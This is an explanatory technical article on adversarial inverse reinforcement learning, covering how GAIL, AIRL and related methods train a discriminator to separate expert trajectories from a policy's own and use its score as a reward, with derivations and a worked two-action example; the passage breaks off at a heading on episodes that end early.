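# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: training a reward model to tell expert trajectories from a policy's own

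## Demonstrations, rewards and the problem of inferring one from the other

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a machine to behave like an expert, using recordings of the expert's behaviour. It trains a policy, which produces behaviour, alongside a discriminator, which learns to tell that behaviour from the expert's. The discriminator's output is the reward that the policy is trained to increase. Researchers developed the method in 2016 and 2017 on simulated control problems and have since tried it on language models. It combines the older methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, and generative adversarial networks, which first became known for producing realistic images.

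### Acting for a reward

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving to motivate the subject, and the same example can illustrate the basic terms. At each moment the car is in a *state*, which includes its speed, its lane and the positions of the vehicles around it. The driver takes an *action*, such as braking or changing lane, and a new state follows, partly by chance because other drivers act too. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Running a policy from a starting state produces a *trajectory* τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), which here is one drive from start to finish.

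A *reward function* r(s, a) attaches a number to each step. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, and the *discounted return* of a trajectory is the sum

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a drive that earns 1, then 1, then −5 for cutting in too close has a return of 1 + 0.9 − 4.05 = −2.15. In reinforcement learning, the learner tries to find the policy with the highest expected return, but it does not know how the environment responds and has to find out by acting. The states, actions, transition probabilities, starting states, discount factor and reward together form a Markov decision process.

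All of this assumes that somebody can write the reward down. A good driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could assign weights to these factors. Engineers often end up adjusting a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, although demonstrating the task is much easier.

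### Copying the actions

*Behaviour cloning* is the direct way to use demonstrations. It treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action in that state as the correct answer, then fits the policy by ordinary supervised learning, raising the probability of the recorded actions. It needs neither a reward function nor interaction with the environment, so a driving policy can be fully trained before it controls a car. An early success was ALVINN, a driving system from Carnegie Mellon University. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how its network, with a 30-by-32 input image and one hidden layer of five units, learned to map images to steering actions and drove a vehicle across North America. The known weakness of cloning is that small mistakes lead the policy into states missing from the demonstrations, where it makes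 larger mistakes.

A cloned policy also doesn't show what the driver was trying to achieve. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish how an expert solves a task from why the expert acts that way. The reason matters most when conditions change. Traffic is different on every trip, so a car that retraced the expert's exact path would soon hit something, whereas a preference for keeping a safe distance applies on any road. Abbeel and Ng go further, arguing from what they call a presupposition of the whole field, that the reward is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. Whether a *learned* reward transfers is a separate, empirical question.

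### Working back to the reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is near-optimal. Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the name covers both the problem and the methods for solving it. The problem has no unique answer because a large set of rewards makes the same observed policy optimal, which Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The most extreme example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

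Two ambiguities are at work here, and Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep them apart:

- Many policies can explain one set of demonstrations. Recordings cover only some situations, and policies that agree there may differ everywhere else. Even a summary such as "two lane changes per trip" fits a driver who always makes two and a driver who makes none on one trip and four on the next.
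- Many rewards can explain one policy. A driver who stays in the middle lane may like that lane, or may dislike the traffic that merges on the right. On a road without slip roads the two rewards would lead to different driving.

More data of the same kind does not resolve the second ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. For problems that also reward randomness in the policy, they show that it helps to have demonstrations for the same reward under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, but most demonstration sets have neither.

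Any reward that leads to the expert's behaviour is good enough for imitation in the original environment. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's true reward, even if it does not recover that reward. This guarantee does not extend to using the learned reward in a new environment.

### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the first ambiguity by making the expert probabilistic. They describe each trajectory by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average features, they choose the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one that adds no further preferences of its own. Where actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

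p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,  with Z = Σ exp(R(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′.

R(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory, and Z is the *partition function*, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose three routes lead to work, with total rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so Z is about 11.1, and the model predicts that the driver will take the routes about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. Poor choices have a low but nonzero probability, so the model suits human demonstrations that contain mistakes. Where outcomes are random, the exponential is multiplied by the transition probabilities.

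Because the model compares whole routes, it gives equally good routes the same probability. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths from A to B. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that chooses one turning at a time, splitting probability evenly at each junction, gives one path a half and the other two a quarter each, only because of where the roads fork.

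The all-zero reward no longer fits every set of demonstrations, since it would make all routes equally likely. But the second ambiguity remains. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Reward shaping, which adds differences of state potentials, also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held back from training, its predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of the distance with the real one. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4 per cent. The best other IRL model reached 77.7 per cent, only 1.1 points lower.

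### Why the classical methods are expensive

Fitting the model means adjusting the reward until the demonstrations become as probable as possible. The log-probability of a demonstration is R(τ) − log Z, and its gradient with respect to the reward's parameters, averaged over the demonstrations, is

(average of ∇R over the expert's trajectories) − (average of ∇R over trajectories from p).

The first average comes from the recordings. The second depends on how an agent with the current reward would behave, which is itself a planning problem. Ziebart and colleagues solve it with two passes through the road map. The backward pass calculates the probability of each turn, and the forward pass calculates how often the agent would visit each road. They then update the reward weights and repeat both passes.

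Abbeel and Ng's earlier algorithm has the same structure. It finds the reward on which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for that reward, adds it to the collection and repeats. They proved that, for k features and a tolerance ε, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)). But each round requires solving a complete reinforcement-learning problem, which an exact solver could do on their 128-by-128 test grid but not for a walking robot. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, observe that computing Z exactly is practical only in small, discrete domains and impossible where nobody knows the transition probabilities.

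One way out is to estimate Z from samples. Guided cost learning, a method that Finn and colleagues build on (a cost is a reward with its sign reversed), draws trajectories from a policy with density q(τ) and uses the identity

Z = average of exp(R(τ)) / q(τ) over trajectories from q.

The estimate is very noisy if q rarely produces trajectories with high rewards, so the method also trains the policy towards high reward and high entropy. The best possible sampler is the maximum-entropy distribution. Because the policy only has to supply decent samples, it no longer has to be fully optimized for the current reward before the reward is updated, and the two can improve together.

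### Generative adversarial networks

The same alternation existed in image modelling. A generative adversarial network consists of a *generator*, which turns random noise into samples, and a *discriminator* D, which receives a sample x and outputs the probability that x is real. Let p be the density of the real data and q that of the generator. The discriminator's training minimises the cross-entropy loss

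L(D) = E over p of [−log D(x)] + E over q of [−log(1 − D(x))],

which is large when D gives a low probability to the right answer. The generator's training pushes the other way, towards samples that D classifies as real.

For a fixed generator the best discriminator has a simple form. At any single x the loss contributes −p(x) log D − q(x) log(1 − D). Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

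p(x)/D = q(x)/(1 − D), and therefore D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The contribution is convex in D, so this is the minimum. If a sample is three times as likely under the real data as under the generator, D* is 0.75. If the two densities are equal everywhere, D* is 0.5 everywhere. A good discriminator can therefore be used to estimate a density ratio as well as to classify samples.

In the imitation setting, expert trajectories replace the real images and the policy replaces the generator. Each round of Fu and colleagues' algorithm collects new trajectories from the policy, trains the discriminator on them and on the expert's, turns its output into a reward, and updates the policy on that reward. This saves computation because the update only improves the policy a little before returning to the discriminator, whereas a classical method would solve for the optimal policy at this point. Ho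 and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, draw on an earlier scheme that takes a single policy step per round and limits how much that step can change the policy. The drawback is that each model trains against an unfinished version of the other, while the formula for D* assumes a fixed generator.

### What the two sides have to agree on

Matching an expert's trajectories one by one is unnecessary. Ho and Ermon work with the *occupancy measure* of a policy,

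ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which policy π reaches state s and takes action a there. For the driver, it measures how often she is in the middle lane at a given speed and brakes, with early moments weighted more than late ones. Each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. For any reward function r, a policy's expected return is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) · r(s, a) over all state-action pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return, even under the expert's unknown reward function.

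Ho and Ermon prove that IRL with no restriction or penalty on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning on the learned reward, yields a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. With real data, an exact match would be a mistake. A finite set of recordings omits most state-action pairs in a large environment, and the policy would have to avoid all of them merely because the expert's sample was small. Ho and Ermon therefore replace the exact constraint with a smooth penalty on the difference between the two occupancy measures. A discriminator that compares state-action pairs from the expert and the policy can provide such a penalty.

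### From 2000 to 2017

In 2000, Ng and Russell set out the problem of inferring a reward from demonstrations and showed that many reward functions can explain the same behavior. Abbeel and Ng aimed in 2004 to match the expert's performance rather than recover the reward, and Ziebart and colleagues supplied the probabilistic model in 2008. In 2016, Finn and colleagues showed that guided cost learning is equivalent to a generative adversarial network with a particular form of discriminator, but ran no experiments with it. The same year, Ho and Ermon built a working adversarial algorithm, GAIL, whose discriminator had no restrictions on its form. A year later, Fu and colleagues tested Finn and colleagues' formulation and found that it learned very poorly when the discriminator classified whole trajectories. Their own algorithm, AIRL, classifies single steps instead and has an explicit reward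 function inside the discriminator.

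## One round of the loop, step by step

AIRL and GAIL run the same loop and differ mainly in what goes inside the discriminator. Both start with a fixed set of expert demonstrations, a policy π with parameters θ and a discriminator D with parameters φ, and the parameters usually start at random values. Written for state-action pairs, with the reward that Fu and colleagues use, the loop is:

```
given: expert pairs E, policy π_θ, discriminator D_φ

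repeat for a set number of rounds:
    1. P ← state-action pairs from running π_θ in the environment
    2. φ ← gradient steps that raise log D_φ on E
           and log(1 − D_φ) on P
    3. r(s, a) ← log D_φ(s, a) − log(1 − D_φ(s, a)), for each pair in P
    4. θ ← reinforcement-learning step that raises the expected sum of r
```

### What goes in, what comes out, what stays fixed

Step 1 runs the policy, usually for several episodes, and records a batch of pairs as the policy's half of the data. Neither network changes during this step. The batch is often large; Fu and colleagues collected 10,000 steps per policy update for their simulated walking and swimming robots, and 2,000 for a pendulum. All the expert data in the loop comes from the original recordings.

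In step 2, the discriminator is trained while the policy stays fixed. Expert pairs are labeled 1 and policy pairs 0, and the discriminator fits these labels by logistic regression. The original GAIL paper uses the opposite labels. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that most modern implementations label the expert 1, which suits standard classification software.

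Expert and policy examples should carry equal weight in the loss. Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derive the optimal discriminator from Bayes' rule, and need an even mix of the two to get p/(p + q). With four policy pairs for every expert pair, the best discriminator would be p/(p + 4q), and every logit would be lower by log 4, or about 1.39. Even a perfect imitator would then receive a reward of −1.39 at each step. Averaging the loss over each class separately avoids this problem.

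The amount of discriminator training in each round is a design choice. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the paper that introduced GANs, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) advise against training the discriminator to completion because this would take too much computation and overfit a finite dataset. They take k discriminator steps for each generator step and used k = 1 in their experiments. Ho and Ermon also take one gradient step per round, while Santana's version passes over the data several times.

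Step 3 uses the updated discriminator to compute one reward for each of the policy's pairs, without changing either network. The logit is one of several ways to convert the discriminator's output into a reward, and GAIL uses another.

Step 4 updates the policy using the pairs and their scores, while the discriminator stays fixed. *TAD* (2026), a method for training robot policies on a teacher's trajectories, also keeps the rewards for the current batch fixed while the policy learns from it. Almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm can perform this update. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the size of each policy step so that a noisy estimate doesn't make the policy much worse.

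Santana illustrates a round with invented scores. A trajectory from the current policy scores 0.3. Updating the policy against the fixed discriminator produces a new trajectory that scores 0.7, and retraining the discriminator against the fixed policy then lowers that score to 0.5. A rising score therefore does not by itself show that the policy is improving, because the scale changes between rounds.

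Implementations add steps to this basic loop. Fu and colleagues include policy samples from the previous 20 iterations among the negatives, because a discriminator trained only on the latest batch can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies. The density q in the formula for the optimal discriminator then describes a mixture of recent policies instead of the current one. Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov trained AIRL on video games whose levels change every time in *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020). They ran three to five policy updates for each discriminator update to give the discriminator more varied negatives. They also rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread, since every discriminator update can change the size of the scores. In their comparisons, these two changes made training more stable on most tasks.

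### The discriminator's gradient

Let f(s, a) be the discriminator network's raw output, before a sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

D = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)).

Solving for f gives f = log D − log(1 − D), so the raw output is already the logit reward. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, now averaged over the two sets of pairs:

L(φ) = −(average of log D over E) − (average of log(1 − D) over P).

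For an expert pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to f is −(1 − D). For a policy pair it is D. The full gradient is therefore

∇L = −(average of (1 − D) ∇f over E) + (average of D ∇f over P).

Gradient descent raises f on expert pairs and lowers it on policy pairs, weighting each pair by the probability that the discriminator currently gives to the wrong label. An expert pair with D = 0.95 has a weight of 0.05, while one with D = 0.10 has a weight of 0.90. Most of the update therefore comes from pairs that the discriminator gets wrong.

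The same pair may occur in both sets, since experts and beginners both drive straight on an empty road. Training pushes the pair's score up in proportion to p(1 − D) and down in proportion to qD, where D is the discriminator's output and p and q are the pair's frequencies in the expert and policy sets. The two effects cancel when D = p/(p + q), which is the optimal discriminator's output.

This gradient closely resembles the one in maximum-entropy IRL, except that its second average comes from the policy's latest samples. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) still trains its discriminator on this objective and combines the resulting reward with a second signal based directly on actions.

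### Why the policy needs a different kind of gradient

The discriminator can learn by backpropagation, the chain rule applied layer by layer, because its inputs are recorded numbers and its loss is a smooth function of φ. An image generator can learn the same way. It computes an image x = G(z) from random noise z, so a small change in one of its weights changes the pixels slightly, and the chain rule gives the resulting change in D(x).

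Two breaks in the chain prevent this for a policy. First, the policy computes probabilities and then draws an action at random, so a small change in the probability of braking does not turn a recorded "brake" into a slightly different action. Second, the environment produces the next state through a process whose equations the learner usually does not know. Baram and colleagues trace the error signals through the network and show that the signal for the action stops at the sampling step and the signal for the state goes unused.

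Policy gradients get round both breaks by changing the probabilities of the sampled actions instead of the actions themselves. Leave out discounting and let R(τ) be the sum of the scores along a trajectory, with the discriminator fixed. Then

∇ E[R(τ)] = E[R(τ) ∇ log p(τ)],

where log p(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the starting state, of every action and of every transition. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so the unknown dynamics drop out of the gradient. Scores from before an action cannot depend on it and cancel on average, which leaves

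∇ E[R(τ)] = E[ Σ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Qₜ ],  with Qₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

The update makes an action more likely if high scores followed it, and it needs only sampled trajectories to do so.

Qₜ includes future scores because the discriminator responds to states as well as actions. Baram and colleagues split its density ratio into two factors, which in log form give

logit = log[π_E(a|s) / π(a|s)] + log[d_E(s) / d_π(s)].

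Here π_E is the expert's policy, and d_E and d_π are how often the expert and the learner visit state s. Suppose the learner gets too close to the car in front four times as often as the expert, but brakes just as often once it is there. The first term is 0 and the second is log(1/4), so D is 0.2 and the reward is −1.39. Braking is correct here, and the mistake was closing the gap a few seconds earlier. Qₜ adds up the rewards that follow an action, so the penalty also counts against that earlier decision.

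The estimate is unbiased but noisy, and reducing the noise takes many trajectories. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL, which learns from demonstrations instead of the true reward, needed about as much interaction with the environment as TRPO had needed to train the experts on that reward.

Baram and colleagues passed gradients from the discriminator back through whole trajectories. To do this, they wrote each action as a computed mean plus scaled random noise, which works for continuous actions such as motor torques, and trained a second network to predict the next state. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, their method scored between 3,650 and 3,670 with 4, 11 or 18 demonstrations. The published GAIL results were between 3,601 and 3,615, so final performance improved by less than 2 per cent. Their stronger argument is that the method needs fewer interactions, though the prediction network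 must also stay accurate as the policy changes. For simulators with differentiable physics, *Imitation Learning via Differentiable Physics* (2022) sends gradients through the simulator itself and uses no learned reward.

### Two actions, worked through

The smallest useful example has one state and two actions, a and b. The expert chooses a with probability 0.8, and the policy starts at 0.5. Assume that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round. In the first round,

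D(a) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 and D(b) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286.

The logit rewards are log(0.615/0.385) = +0.47 for a and log(0.286/0.714) = −0.92 for b. The reward is positive for a, which the policy chooses too rarely, and negative for b, which it chooses too often.

For the policy update, take

π_new(action) ∝ π(action) · exp(η · reward), with η = 0.5.

This rule gives the best trade-off between a higher expected reward and a small change in the policy, and η sets how much change is acceptable. It multiplies the probability of a by exp(0.235) = 1.265 and that of b by exp(−0.458) = 0.632. The products are 0.632 and 0.316, and dividing by their sum gives π(a) = 0.667. The discriminator then trains again on the new policy:

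| Round | π(a) before | D(a) | D(b) | Reward for a | Reward for b | π(a) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.615 | 0.286 | +0.47 | −0.92 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.545 | 0.375 | +0.18 | −0.51 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 0.739 | 0.520 | 0.434 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.771 |
| 4 | 0.771 | 0.509 | 0.466 | +0.04 | −0.14 | 0.786 |

Both rewards shrink towards zero, although the expert's preference for a has not changed. The logit reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability to the policy's, so it measures how far the policy's probability for an action is from the expert's. The expert chooses b a fifth of the time. Its reward is negative only because the policy chooses it more often than that, and would become positive if the policy chose it less often.

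The gap between the two rewards is 1.39 in the first round, then 0.69, 0.35 and 0.17, halving each time because η is one half. With η = 1 the policy would reach 0.8 in a single round, but only because this discriminator is exact. Larger steps, or a discriminator that lags behind the policy, can make π(a) overshoot 0.8 and then swing back.

### Where the loop comes to rest

When the policy matches the expert, p equals q for every sample, so D is 1/2 everywhere and every logit reward is zero. The discriminator's gradient is then zero because the upward pull from expert samples cancels the downward pull from policy samples, and the policy's gradient is zero because every action gets the same reward.

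Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the only solution for an unrestricted generator and discriminator. Putting the optimal discriminator into the loss gives

L(D*) = log 4 − 2 · JSD(p, q),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only if they are equal. The loss of an optimal discriminator can therefore never exceed log 4, about 1.386, and reaches that value only when the policy matches the expert. In the two-action example it is already 1.285 in the first round, with the policy still choosing at random. The two distributions overlap so much that even the best classifier does little better than guessing.

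The proof that the loop reaches this point needs stronger assumptions. The discriminator must reach its optimum in every round, and training must update the generator's distribution directly, in sufficiently small steps. In practice, training adjusts a network's weights instead, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer holds. An output of 1/2 from a trained network is also weak evidence of success, since a discriminator that is too small or has barely begun to learn may give the same output for a poor policy.

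### What counts as one sample

The loop works with any type of sample that both the expert and the policy can supply. The type of sample determines what the demonstrations must contain and what it means for the policy to match the expert.

Whole trajectories are the most direct choice, since maximum-entropy IRL assigns probabilities to them, but their density ratios quickly become extreme. If the two-action choice is repeated 100 times, a typical trajectory from the 50/50 policy contains each action about 50 times. That trajectory is 1.6⁵⁰ · 0.4⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, times as likely under the expert as under the policy. The optimal D is therefore practically zero, compared with 0.615 and 0.286 for single choices. The trajectory also receives only one score, even though about half of its actions were the one the expert prefers.

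Fu and colleagues compared two methods that classify single steps, GAIL and AIRL, with one that classifies whole trajectories. The tests used simulated robots, with 50 demonstrations and the same number of samples for each method. On the four-legged Ant, where the expert scored 1,538 and a random policy −108, GAIL scored 1,359, AIRL 1,239 and the trajectory-level method 461. On Swimmer, GAIL and AIRL came close to the expert's 141, but the trajectory-level method scored −10.6, hardly better than a random policy's −11.5. The trajectory-level method worked only on the simplest task, a pendulum. Its discriminator overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor signal.

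Splitting a demonstration into state-action pairs produces dozens or thousands of training examples, each with its own score. This discards the record of which pairs came from the same trajectory, but imitation does not need it, because a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure is the expert's policy. The demonstrations must include the actions, so a video of someone walking is not enough, because it does not record the forces in their joints.

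*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) removes that requirement. Its method, GAIfO, gives the discriminator a state and the next state, D(s, s′), and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged. The policy still chooses actions but is rewarded for their effects, so matching the expert's transitions no longer identifies a single policy. If easing off the accelerator and braking lightly slow a car by the same amount, they produce identical transitions and the discriminator cannot tell them apart. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they aim to reproduce the expert's effect on the environment.

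Dropping the second state as well would be a mistake because, as Torabi and colleagues warn, matching single states can fail on cyclic tasks. For example, a runner circling a track clockwise passes through the same positions as one running anticlockwise, and only pairs of successive positions show the direction.

"Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation" tested GAIfO on simulated control tasks, averaging over ten trials. With numerical descriptions of the state, GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL, which had access to the expert's actions. In most tasks it clearly beat two other methods that learn without recorded actions. One of these, which infers the missing actions and then clones them, did very well at balancing a double pendulum but failed at walking and hopping, probably because its errors accumulated. When the demonstrations were raw images, the discriminator received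 three successive frames, since a single frame does not show speed. GAIfO then fell short of the expert but matched a policy that learned from the same kind of images with the true reward, so the remaining gap may be due more to the use of images than to the imitation method.

Demonstrations without actions can also come from a body unlike the learner's, so some of the recorded transitions may be impossible for the learner. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) uses the robot's experience to estimate which demonstrated transitions the robot could carry out, and weights them accordingly when training the discriminator. Without these weights, the discriminator could keep distinguishing the expert's transitions from the policy's by movements that the robot can never make.

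## How the discriminator's score becomes the policy's reward

The examples so far used the logit as the policy's reward. The choice of formula matters most when the policy's behaviour determines how long an episode lasts. GAIL's formula follows from a theorem about inverse reinforcement learning, which also explains why a classifier can supply a reward.

### Replacing the reward with a distance

Ho and Ermon state the theorem in terms of costs c(s, a), or negative rewards. Their version of IRL looks for the cost under which the expert does best compared with all other policies:

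maximise over c:  min over π of (E_π[c] − H(π)) − E_E[c] − ψ(c).

E_π[c] and E_E[c] are the expected discounted costs of the policy and of the expert. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is larger when its choices are more random. The convex function ψ penalises some cost functions more than others, because an unrestricted cost function could overfit a small dataset. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for the resulting cost function.

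These two stages together give the same policy as a single minimisation with no cost function in it:

minimise over π:  ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π).

Here ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the policy and the expert, and ψ* is the *convex conjugate* of ψ:

ψ*(x) = max over c of (Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a) − ψ(c)).

The proof exchanges a maximum and a minimum. An expected cost is the sum of ρ(s, a) · c(s, a), so the problem is to minimise Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) · c − ψ(c) − H(π) over policies and maximise it over costs. This expression is convex in ρ_π and concave in c, so the order of the two operations does not affect the solution. Maximising over c first turns the first two terms into ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E), by the definition of ψ*, and leaves only a minimisation over policies.

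In the first round of the two-action example, ρ_π − ρ_E is −0.3 for a and +0.3 for b. Suppose ψ is zero when both actions' costs lie between −1 and 1, and infinite otherwise. The policy then looks worst relative to the expert when the cost is −1 for a and +1 for b, which gives ψ* = 0.6. The conjugate therefore measures how much worse than the expert the policy could be under the least favourable allowed cost.

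If the regularizer ψ penalizes no cost function, an arbitrarily large cost can multiply even the smallest mismatch between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures. ψ* is then infinite unless the two measures are identical. Requiring an exact match is undesirable with a finite set of recordings, and in a large environment it would also impose more constraints than any algorithm could handle.

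A policy can perform well if its occupancy measure approximately matches the expert's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives a bound for rewards between −1 and 1. If the two occupancy measures, scaled to sum to one, differ by ε in total, the policy's return is at most ε/(1 − γ) below the expert's. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the gap is at most 1, while returns can reach 100.

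A very restrictive ψ causes the opposite problem. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm allows only cost functions that are weighted sums of hand-chosen features, so ψ* compares only the average features of the two policies. If no such sum explains the expert's behaviour, imitation can fail. Ho and Ermon tested two methods with similarly restricted cost functions on the four-legged Ant. With four demonstrations, the two methods scored −2,053 and −5,744, while random actions scored −70 and GAIL scored 3,187.

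### Costs as prices

Matching the expert exactly means maximising entropy subject to one constraint for each state-action pair, ρ_π(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a). The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a multiplier, called a *dual variable*, which here is the cost c(s, a).

The cost of a state-action pair rises when the policy uses the pair more often than the expert does, and falls when it uses the pair less often. At the right costs, a policy that minimises its expected cost minus its entropy reproduces the expert's frequencies. Classical IRL methods, which solve a full reinforcement-learning problem between reward updates, are a form of *dual ascent* on these costs.

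The proof covers finite sets of states and actions and assumes the occupancy measure can be adjusted directly. It exchanges a maximum and a minimum, which depends on convexity that is lost with neural networks. Ho and Ermon also gave the entropy term a weight of zero in all their experiments except Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, where a weight of 0.001 improved the average score with four demonstrations from −67 to −32.

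### The penalty that produces a classifier

GAIL's choice of ψ is easier to follow with rewards instead of costs, and with D as the probability that a pair came from the expert. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, restate it in this form. The penalty allows only positive rewards and charges the average, over the expert's pairs, of

r − log(1 − exp(−r)).

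Every positive r corresponds to exactly one D between 0 and 1 through r = −log(1 − D). With this substitution the charge becomes −log(1 − D) − log D. The quantity that IRL maximises, apart from the entropy, is the expert's expected reward minus the policy's, minus the charge:

E_E[−log(1 − D)] + E_π[log(1 − D)] + E_E[log(1 − D) + log D]
= E_E[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)].

The last line is the discriminator's cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so finding the best reward under this penalty is the same as training a classifier. As in a GAN, a policy trained against the best classifier minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures. The penalty is lowest at D = 1/2 and grows without limit as D approaches 0 or 1, which discourages extreme scores on the expert's data.

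Other penalties lead to other divergences. An *f-divergence* compares two distributions through their ratio:

D_f(p, q) = Σ q(x) · f(p(x)/q(x)), where f is convex and f(1) = 0.

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, show that a suitable ψ exists for each f-divergence. AIRL's logit reward, which Fu and colleagues derived from maximum-entropy IRL, belongs to the same family.

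### Five formulas

An optimal discriminator's logit is log u, where u = ρ_E/ρ_π is the ratio of the expert's frequency to the policy's. A reward formula turns this ratio into the reward the policy is trained to increase. The table applies five formulas to the first round of the two-action example. FAIRL is Ghasemipour and colleagues' variant of AIRL, which changes only the reward.

| Reward | Possible values | Action a (D = 0.615) | Action b (D = 0.286) | At D = 0.5 | Associated divergence |
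|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), used in GAIL | above 0 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.69 | Jensen–Shannon |
| log D | below 0 | −0.49 | −1.25 | −0.69 | one with no common name |
| log D − log(1 − D), used in AIRL | any number | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0 | reverse KL |
| D | between 0 and 1 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.50 | Vincze–Le Cam |
| −u log u, used in FAIRL | up to 0.37 | −0.75 | 0.37 | 0 | forward KL |

*f-IRL* (2020) gives the same divergences for GAIL, FAIRL and the reverse-KL method. Papers are less consistent about GAIL's reward formula. Ghasemipour and colleagues write it as log D, while Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, list −log(1 − D) and treat log D as a later heuristic. The original GAIL paper uses log D as a *cost* and labels the classes the other way round, so its reward is −log(1 − D) with the labels switched back.

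KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q), which depends on the order of its arguments. Forward KL is KL(ρ_E, ρ_π) and reverse KL is KL(ρ_π, ρ_E). Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise. A policy that always passes on the left has a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.69, but an infinite forward KL because it never passes on the right. A policy that goes left, right and straight into the obstacle equally often has a forward KL of log 1.5, or 0.41, but an infinite reverse KL because the expert never hits the obstacle. Reverse KL is therefore lower for the first policy, which is clearly preferable for a driver because it avoids the obstacle.

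Ghasemipour and colleagues expected reverse KL to have an advantage for this reason, but their robot experiments neither confirmed nor refuted it. They say a proper test would need experts who solve the task in several ways.

The rewards also differ in what a small policy step achieves when they are held fixed, which the last column of the table does not show. For the logit, the average reward is exactly minus the reverse KL, and a small step lowers that divergence. For −log(1 − D), a small step lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence. FAIRL's average reward is minus the forward KL, but a small step need not lower it. In the two-action example, FAIRL gives a negative reward to a and a positive one to b, so the policy would choose b more often and move further from the expert.

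The experimental results for FAIRL are mixed. With four demonstrations, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that FAIRL scored higher than AIRL on Ant (6,607 to 6,024) and slightly lower on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot (7,924 to 8,043). They add that either method can outperform the other with enough tuning. Chirra and colleagues used the same settings for all formulas and found that FAIRL did poorly on both of their sets of tasks. They suspect the cause is its reward, which falls exponentially once the logit is positive.

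### When an episode can end early

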